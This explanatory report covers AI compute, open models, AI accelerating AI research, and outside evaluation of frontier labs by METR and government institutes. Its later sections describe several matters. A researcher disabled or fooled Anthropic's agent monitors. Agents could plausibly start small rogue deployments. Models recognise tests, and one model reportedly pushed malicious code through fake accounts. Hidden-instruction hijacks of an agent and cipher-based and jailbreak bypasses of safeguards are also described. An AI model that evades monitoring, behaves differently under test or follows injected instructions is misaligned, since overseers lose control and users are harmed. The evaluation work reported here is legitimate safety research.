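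Britain has done more to build its own machines. Its AI Research Resource began with £250 million for two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises a government-commissioned evaluation by the consultancy London Economics. Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects, and about two-fifths of all users said their access had led to new products, services or other innovations. The consultants called the speed of the set-up "remarkable".

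These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because people who have received free computer time have good reason to praise it, and Salmon mentions no comparison with applicants who were turned down. There was enough capacity during the period the consultants studied, but they saw signs that demand was already reaching the limit as the government gave time to start-ups as well.

Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips. If each did as much work as the H100s in the Harvard example, the machine could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final run in under three weeks and complete the assumed frontier run in about seven years. Britain plans to make its resource 20 times as large by 2030. That would be enough for a frontier run of today's scale, but the labs will almost certainly be using far more computing power by then.

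Public machines also become outdated quickly. Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) warned in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* that a one-time purchase could leave researchers with plentiful but obsolete chips. In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a worldwide ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. Governments would need to budget for replacements from the start, as the cloud companies do.

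Planning is difficult because nobody has a good estimate of demand. Another report for the British government puts current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Even the current figure is hard to believe for Britain alone, because it would keep about four million H100s running constantly, nearly a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

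### Two models built in the open

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, has gone furthest in showing what developers can build outside companies. Besides the weights of its OLMo language models, it publishes the training data, the code, and copies of the models saved during training. Other researchers can therefore check whether a test question was in the training data, or look for when in training a model learned a skill. They have to guess at both with models like DeepSeek's, because outsiders have only the weights.

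Ai2 released OLMo 3 in November 2025, having trained it on up to 1,024 H100s, a cluster about the size of Harvard's. The larger version has 32 billion parameters and was pretrained on nearly 6 trillion tokens. By the 6*ND* rule, this pretraining takes about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or roughly a month on the hypothetical Harvard cluster.

In Stanford HAI's chart of results from a 2025 mathematics competition, OLMo 3 scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%, so OLMo got three times as many questions wrong. Stanford HAI therefore seems generous in counting the competition among the tests on which the updated OLMo 3.1 was comparable to Grok 4. OLMo's result is still impressive for a far smaller model, which a school or hospital could run on its own hardware.

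Stanford HAI also credits the result to careful selection of training data alone. Ai2 did work hard on data selection, but it also trained the reasoning version on answers written by models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. OLMo 3 therefore shows that a nonprofit can build a good model in public when some companies release strong models for it to learn from, but not that it could have got as far without them.

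Ai2 faces the same competition for people as any university. Its former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, joined Microsoft's superintelligence team in 2026, along with several other Ai2 researchers. Ai2 has also relied on outside money, including $152 million that the NSF and Nvidia promised in 2025 for open models and the equipment to train them.

Apertus is closer to a pure university project. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. They excluded websites whose owners had told AI companies not to collect their text, even if the text had been collected before the owners objected.

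Training Apertus took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the 6*ND* rule, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 and about the same as Microsoft's MAI Thinking 1. A small country's public supercomputer therefore matched one of the world's richest companies on this measure. Apertus did well on multilingual tests but was far behind DeepSeek's and Microsoft's models in mathematics and programming.

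A shortage of compute can't explain that difference. The Swiss team had less experience with post-training, and its first release didn't include the long reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason. Its stricter rules on data probably weakened the model too. Microsoft also had another nine months of published research to draw on. People who have trained several large models before may be the scarcest resource for a university that has just been given a supercomputer.

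The Swiss team was not trying to beat DeepSeek, though. A government may want a model for public services that works in a language with few speakers and has training data it can inspect. Such a government may prefer Apertus to a stronger model whose developer discloses neither its data nor methods.

### Ideas that started small

Some of the methods that frontier labs depend on came from university researchers with modest equipment. Taufer and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed much of its theory at the University of Massachusetts from around 1980, partly with public grants. They received the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in March 2025. Labs now use reinforcement learning to train nearly every leading model, but a company looking for a product in 1980 would not have waited that long for results.

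A more recent example is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published in 2022. A Transformer compares every token with every other, so a text of 8,192 tokens produces a table of about 67 million scores. Earlier programs wrote this table to the chip's large but slow memory and then read it back. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory, keeps running totals, and never stores the whole table. It gives the same result apart from rounding, and it made training GPT-2 up to three times faster. Developers adopted it widely. Dao and his colleagues needed a detailed understanding of chips to develop it, but could do the work with only a few.

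Another Stanford group simplified the method that OpenAI had used to turn GPT-3 into a helpful assistant. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that a developer needs neither the second model that predicts people's preferences nor the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation, takes a prompt *x*, the answer *y<sub>w</sub>* that a person preferred and the answer *y<sub>l</sub>* that the person rejected, and adjusts the model to reduce

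$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, and π<sub>0</sub> is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training began. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred answer more likely than the frozen copy does, and the rejected answer less likely. The constant β controls how far the model can move away from the copy. This method is much like ordinary training on examples, so a group with a few chips can use it.

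Universities have also written many of the tests that companies use to compare their models. In 2023 a Princeton-led team collected 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects and tested whether models could fix them. The best model they initially tried, Claude 2, solved about 2%. The test, SWE-bench, became one of the standard measures of programming ability, and companies competed on it for the next two years. Creating it required judgement about what to measure and careful checking, but the team didn't need to pretrain a model.

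These examples are successes, and most university papers have no such effect. Even the successful methods still had to be tested on larger computers, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Rafailov and his colleagues tested their method on models of up to about 6 billion parameters. Meta later used it in training Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion, and this showed the rest of the field that the method worked at that size.

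## AI that speeds up AI research, and who has access to it

Google, Meta and xAI acquired tacit knowledge by hiring the people who had it. Some of that knowledge may now be in the labs' own AI models, which write code, run experiments and look for faults in training runs. Unlike an employee, a model can't leave for another company, and its owner can run thousands of copies at once. The owner also decides who else can use it and when.

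Staff at a lab usually work with a new model before the public does, and some models are never released. If those models make research much faster, universities and rival companies will fall behind, and more chips and better recruiting won't fully close the gap. The size of the gap will depend on how much the models speed up research and how long the labs keep the best ones to themselves.

### How OpenAI counts agent labour

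OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

The post's best-known figure is that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August 2026. OpenAI added up the running time of all the agents and counted every eight hours as a day, so the figure means 24.8 hours of running time for each human workday, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. Someone who ran four agents for a little over six hours would match it. The human side of the ratio includes managers and the people who maintain the computers, because OpenAI counts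 everyone in the research organisation as a researcher.

The figure counts the hours agents ran, although Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of "research output" per day. An agent that spends five hours on a useless experiment adds five hours to the total. The figure does show how quickly habits changed, since the agents' total was below the human total before June.

OpenAI also found that the agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents wrote a lot of code and helped to monitor training runs, but high-level planning made up very little of their output. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI cautions that its researchers had much more computing power by then, which would have increased the number anyway.

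The clearest sign of expertise moving into models, though a small one, is that OpenAI researchers went to colleagues for help less often during 2026. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel fell too. Colleagues normally pass on this kind of troubleshooting knowledge in person and rarely write it up in a paper. A customer who rents the same model gets its general skill at finding faults, but presumably not the internal code and records that help it with OpenAI's own systems.

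Customers would also struggle to afford as much AI use as OpenAI's own researchers. By mid-August, the median researcher there used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside developers pay, and someone at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively, though OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its list prices. Most academic AI researchers had no budget to rent chips in 2024, so a university with access to the same model could still get much less work out of it.

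Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. This is weak evidence of faster research, because models may use more lines than a person would for the same job, and engineers may now ask for programs that weren't worth writing before.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, tried to measure the effect on progress itself. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic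 did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. Epoch AI's basic method treats each score as

$$s_{mb}=\sigma\bigl(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\bigr)$$

Here *s* is the share of test *b* that model *m* gets right, *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. When a model gets nearly everything right, a wide range of abilities fits its scores equally well, so the estimate of its ability depends more on assumptions about difficulty. This is a growing problem at Anthropic, whose models now score close to the maximum on many tests.

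METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

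The overall judgement applies to "well-specified tasks", which a program or another model can mark. Progress on messier work could be slower. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR's team was not unanimous and worked from records and interviews, without asking to try the unreleased models.

Even if progress did double, AI may not be the reason. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

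nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), offers a different explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to explain it. Anthropic showed no such change until late 2025, so it may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later. METR found that Anthropic's newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. This doesn't refute nostalgebraist, who is also describing a lasting change.

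METR might have evidence that would settle the matter, but its readers can't see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. If that was its real reason, Anthropic believes it has know-how that its rivals lack. It also had a commercial interest in secrecy, because it was about to sell shares to the public.

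### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had already published a less informative version of its views in an August risk report, which put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa, in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR, which read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

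Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. On 10 November it amended its securities filing to say it had done so. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

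Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. From the public documents, she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The words "or expect" let Anthropic declare the threshold met without deciding whether she was right. That is sensible for a warning, which is most useful before the event, but outsiders learned little from the declaration about how much AI was already helping.

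### Why the effect on researchers could be larger

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, Cotra argues, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Models improve because labs use more training compute and because researchers find methods that get more out of it. Call the two growth rates *g<sub>c</sub>* and *g<sub>s</sub>*. If the total doubles while compute grows as before, the growth from better methods must rise by a factor of

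$$\frac{2(g_s+g_c)-g_c}{g_s}=2+\frac{g_c}{g_s}$$

This is 3 if methods and compute contributed equally at first, and 2.5 if methods contributed twice as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Finding better methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of their product. Two to three times the progress with the same number of chips would therefore require four to nine times the labour. She raises this estimate to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

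This is close to what Anthropic's employees reported in informal Slack polls, where they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because it depends on the calculation's assumptions. If labour had twice as much influence as experiment compute, the result would be roughly three to five times before the last adjustment. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

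Outside researchers use AI too, so a tenfold speed-up from AI would not put Anthropic's researchers ten times ahead of them. Outsiders are disadvantaged only by the gap between the lab's internal model and the best one they can pay to use. That gap may be small if labs release their models within weeks, but it would be larger if they waited a year, especially if each model helped to build the next.

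### OpenAI's record of prediction errors

OpenAI was more open on 22 November, when its chief scientist published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that this would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought it was worth doing because developers urgently needed shared safety measures. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the disclosure "great and rare transparency".

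Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For a text of *T* tokens, it is

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A program takes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next and adds up the negative natural logarithms. A probability of 1 adds nothing, one half adds 0.69, and one in a hundred adds 4.6. The average per token is the loss, or log-perplexity. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, the number of equally likely choices that would leave a guesser just as uncertain.

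Perplexity on test text from OpenAI's own code fell from about 2.7 choices for GPT-3.5 (a loss of 0.99) to 2.1 for the model behind the company's recent mathematical results (0.76), according to figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because likely continuations can be given short encodings. The newer model could therefore store the same code in 23% less space than GPT-3.5.

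*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports an analysis that METR's researchers completed in only two days. They fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new. Under the usual scaling law, the decline should slow if compute grows steadily, because each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of a shrinking remainder. So either compute grew much faster than before or OpenAI found better methods.

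The better methods may have come from people. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a base model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this reading, OpenAI fixed an old problem and then caught up quickly because it already had plenty of chips. OpenAI's own account supports this for the start of the acceleration. Its median researcher was making only modest use of coding agents in January, so agents probably contributed little to a model finished by March, though they could have contributed more to later ones.

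Loss also leaves out a lot of what makes a model useful. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December. He notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code. Vladimir Ivanov estimated the size of this omission for open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. With loss held fixed, these models still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. The result may not hold for closed models.

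OpenAI's model loss, which measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, shows a sudden change that two indices of general capability don't. On 5 December METR researchers hypothesized that this is because models differ in how well they use many tokens to work out an answer, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers.

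Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's measurements because the test text is private. But they could argue about the published numbers within days, and a pseudonymous commentator could propose an explanation that METR's analysis had left out. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can scrutinize the redacted evidence in this way.

### What agents could not do alone

AI has not yet replaced the labs' researchers. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though employees described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon do so. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

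Progress could still have doubled, because METR's estimate concerns what Anthropic's researchers achieve with AI. An agent that builds and runs experiments quickly can save an expert a lot of time, even if it would choose poor experiments on its own. For now, such agents probably make experienced researchers more valuable, since these researchers can direct more work and are better at spotting flawed results.

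### An old problem and a public model

The same combination is available outside the labs. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution to a problem about minimum spanning trees that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. If the points are towns and the weights are cable lengths, it is the layout that joins all the towns with the least cable. A simple way to find one is to sort the links by weight and add each in turn unless it would close a loop. Sorting takes more than linear time, so doubling the number of links more than doubles the work.

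In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found a method that takes linear time on average but relies on random choices. Bernard Chazelle's method, published in 2000, avoids randomness and is almost linear. Its running time includes an extra factor that grows without limit, but so slowly that it stays at four or less for any network a computer could store. Khanna, Putterman and Song removed that factor. Their algorithm may never save anyone a noticeable amount of time, so its value is mostly in showing that linear time is possible without randomness.

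The three researchers wrote that the main ideas in their paper were "entirely generated by AI". They verified, simplified and clarified the proof. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who discussed the paper in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which anyone can pay to use. He says using AI this way has become standard in the field.

A rented model can therefore give people outside the labs abilities that even specialists did not have a year earlier. But its users still need to recognise a good answer, much as Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm needs knowledge of its own to use other people's. A customer without such knowledge could have received the same pages from Astra and been unable to tell them from a convincing mistake. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because an expert can check a proof by reading it, whereas testing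 a new idea for training a frontier model requires a large cluster.

Ten weeks earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to how AI companies were using their subject. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and his co-signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that the companies' race to solve famous ones harms mathematics, because a solution is only a proxy for the real aim, understanding. The spanning-tree paper partly answers this objection, since its authors worked to make the proof understandable. A company that wants publicity for solving a problem has less reason to spend time doing this.

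People also disagree over who should get the credit. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

Under the Leiden rule, Khanna, Putterman and Song get full credit for ideas that they say were not theirs. OpenAI's practice is to put the company's name on the paper. When its staff have used a model to solve a problem outside their own field, that name suggests expertise that perhaps none of its employees has. Universities use publications to decide whom to hire and promote, so either convention could mislead a committee about whether a candidate could have found the proof, or even checked it.

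## METR and the government institutes: testing models that others built

Checking a company's claims about an unreleased AI model requires both expertise and the company's permission. METR, the Berkeley nonprofit that measured the pace of progress at Anthropic, depends on such permission for much of its work, as do the British and American government institutes.

### What each kind of access reveals

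| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Ask questions and set tasks, as a customer would | That a particular failure happens |
| Version without safeguards | Make requests that the public version refuses | What the model could do for someone who got past the refusals |
| Reasoning text and internal activity | Read the model's working and study the numbers inside it | Some of the reasons for an answer |
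| Internal documents | Follow the company's full argument, including parts it does not publish | Whether the argument holds if the documents are accurate |
| Staff and internal systems | Ask follow-up questions, read logs and attack the safeguards | Whether the documents are accurate |

With the public product, one harmful answer proves that a model can fail, but good answers prove much less. If a model fails a fraction *p* of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

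$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 harmless answers in a row, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a service that answers a billion questions a week would give a million harmful answers.

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in normal use, but recent models can often recognise a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

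That question is hard to settle from transcripts alone, but someone with access to the model's internals has a better chance. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. An outside evaluator would need the weights, or the company's help, to repeat the experiment.

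An evaluator can use a company's documents to find gaps in its argument, but has to trust the company's description of its own tests. For a review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that the company had removed from the public version, an internal review, and answers to about two dozen questions.

METR had greater access for a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent several weeks working at Anthropic and tried to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR concluded that current models would find this very hard, because AI agents do much of their planning in text that monitors can read. If the monitors had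 also read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

Anthropic's documents did not reveal either half of that result. In the pilot, METR also found that the internal agents at all four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions noted in the report.

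### METR reads Anthropic's risk report

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also claims that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop most remaining harmful behaviour. Anthropic lists several ways the assessment could be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also had Claude review the assessment.

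Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but removed nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

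METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

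Agreeing with the conclusion while rejecting most of the argument is less odd than it sounds. In simplified form, the risk is a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{catastrophe})=P(\text{misaligned})\times P(\text{capable}\mid\text{misaligned})\times P(\text{safeguards fail}\mid\text{both})$$

A company can keep the product small by keeping any one of the three factors small. METR relied mostly on the second being small, but that is the factor most likely to rise with each new model. A more capable model may also be better at evading monitors, which would raise the third. METR's agreement therefore applied to the models Anthropic had in July and gives little reassurance about their successors.

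In May, METR had already reached a similarly divided verdict on the part of Anthropic's February report about automated research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It also relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. The latter is weaker evidence, because a user who had managed this might not announce it.

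METR's separate measurements gave it a basis for checking the report in May. The October reviewers saw more of Anthropic's reasoning than the public could, but they couldn't tell from a document whether Anthropic had overlooked something. That summer, preparing material for an outside review had exposed such an oversight by Anthropic's staff. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that employees assembling the material for METR found a set of records that their earlier search had missed, and that the set contained another incident.

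Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, scientists with no stake in a lab could join the debate, and readers could tell whether an evaluator was competent or just friendly to the company.

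By this standard, the October review falls short, because readers can't see the examples that lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring. The November review was worse for readers, because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence on research speed. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that this left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR does at least disclose when redactions affect its conclusions, so readers know which ones they must take on trust.

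### Who pays METR, and who can overrule it

Donors fund METR's work. METR says they include the Sijbrandij Foundation, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, which finds backers for large charitable projects. AI companies have given METR the model access and free usage it needs for its tests. Its founder, Beth Barnes, a co-author of the October review, has written that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Barnes says METR is open to donations from individual lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations make up less than half of its funding.

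Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had only about 35 employees to study several companies, one of which employs thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at the labs, and it works from a research centre that also hosts lab employees. Its free use of models would be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

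The indirect grant is weak evidence of bias, and METR has published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. The social ties are harder to dismiss, because they could soften a judgement without anyone intending it. But people who can evaluate a frontier model have often worked at a company that builds one, as Barnes did at OpenAI, or know people who work at one. If METR hired only people with no connections to the labs, it would probably lose expertise it needs.

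Gyges also objects that METR has no authority. Anthropic can end the arrangement, which a bank can't do with its regulator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced new terms for METR on 15 October, but they are only a partial improvement. METR employees now have access comparable to a staff member's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), a French news report, says there are six of them and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

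METR can therefore now embarrass Anthropic without its consent, but it can't delay a release, and better staffing or funding would not change that. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Using several evaluators reduces the damage if one is too friendly to the company, provided they see enough to disagree with one another.

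### The British and American institutes

A government institute doesn't need donations from people in the AI industry. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced one the same month. Both governments dropped "safety" from the names in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

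| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency |
| Funding | £66 million a year | Up to $10 million in the 2024 financial year |
| Early agreements with labs | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | OpenAI and Anthropic, from August 2024 |
| Main public work | Tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards | Security tests, standards and comparisons with Chinese models |

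The British institute has roughly eight times as much money, although the funding figures are for different years. UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The British government has therefore acquired expertise in evaluation much as Meta acquired expertise in building models, by hiring people from the labs, though it pays them civil-service salaries.

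Neither government gave its institute the legal power to make a company hand over a model. Companies cooperate because they want their models tested, want goodwill or want to avoid stricter rules. The American pre-release process that Gemini 4 went through, for example, was voluntary. European law does impose some duties to evaluate models.

Even without legal powers, the institutes have found faults that the companies missed. In 2025 CAISI's testers combined ordinary software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on its customers' behalf, with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent. The attack could give an outsider control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI's staff had not trained ChatGPT Agent, but they knew how attackers combine small weaknesses, a security skill that predates language models.

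Anthropic gave both institutes versions of its models without safeguards, early versions of the safeguards, and documents about how the safeguards worked. The testers bypassed the safeguards in several ways, including by writing harmful requests in cipher. One attack led Anthropic to redesign part of its system. A tester limited to the public product might eventually have found the same attack, but would have had trouble telling which layer of the safeguards had failed.

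UK AISI published a broader summary of its work in December 2025, covering more than 30 models. Models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks that year, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Its testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. They took about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. That is a large improvement, although seven hours of expert work would not deter a determined group. Models have advanced considerably since then, so the cybersecurity figures are useful mainly as a record of how fast they were improving.

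CAISI did not need DeepSeek's agreement to run its best-known comparison, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

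The measured gap is too large to be explained by chance results on a few questions. However, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the commerce secretary used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI. A government evaluator can be independent of the labs and still have an interest in which country's labs look better. Outsiders can check this evaluation because they can download the same DeepSeek models, but they can't check UK AISI's tests of unreleased models in this way.

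### University tests and audits

University researchers have little privileged access to models, so their main contribution has been tests that anyone can run. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues, mostly at New York University, published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had or were pursuing doctorates. Experts in a question's field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with full use of the web and more than half an hour spent on each question. GPT-4 got 39%, and about two years later leading models passed 90%.

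The 34% result was unusual because it showed that searching the web was not enough to answer the questions. Scientists spent many hours establishing it, but it took almost no compute. The test can't show whether a model would be useful in a laboratory, because real research problems don't come with four answers to choose from.

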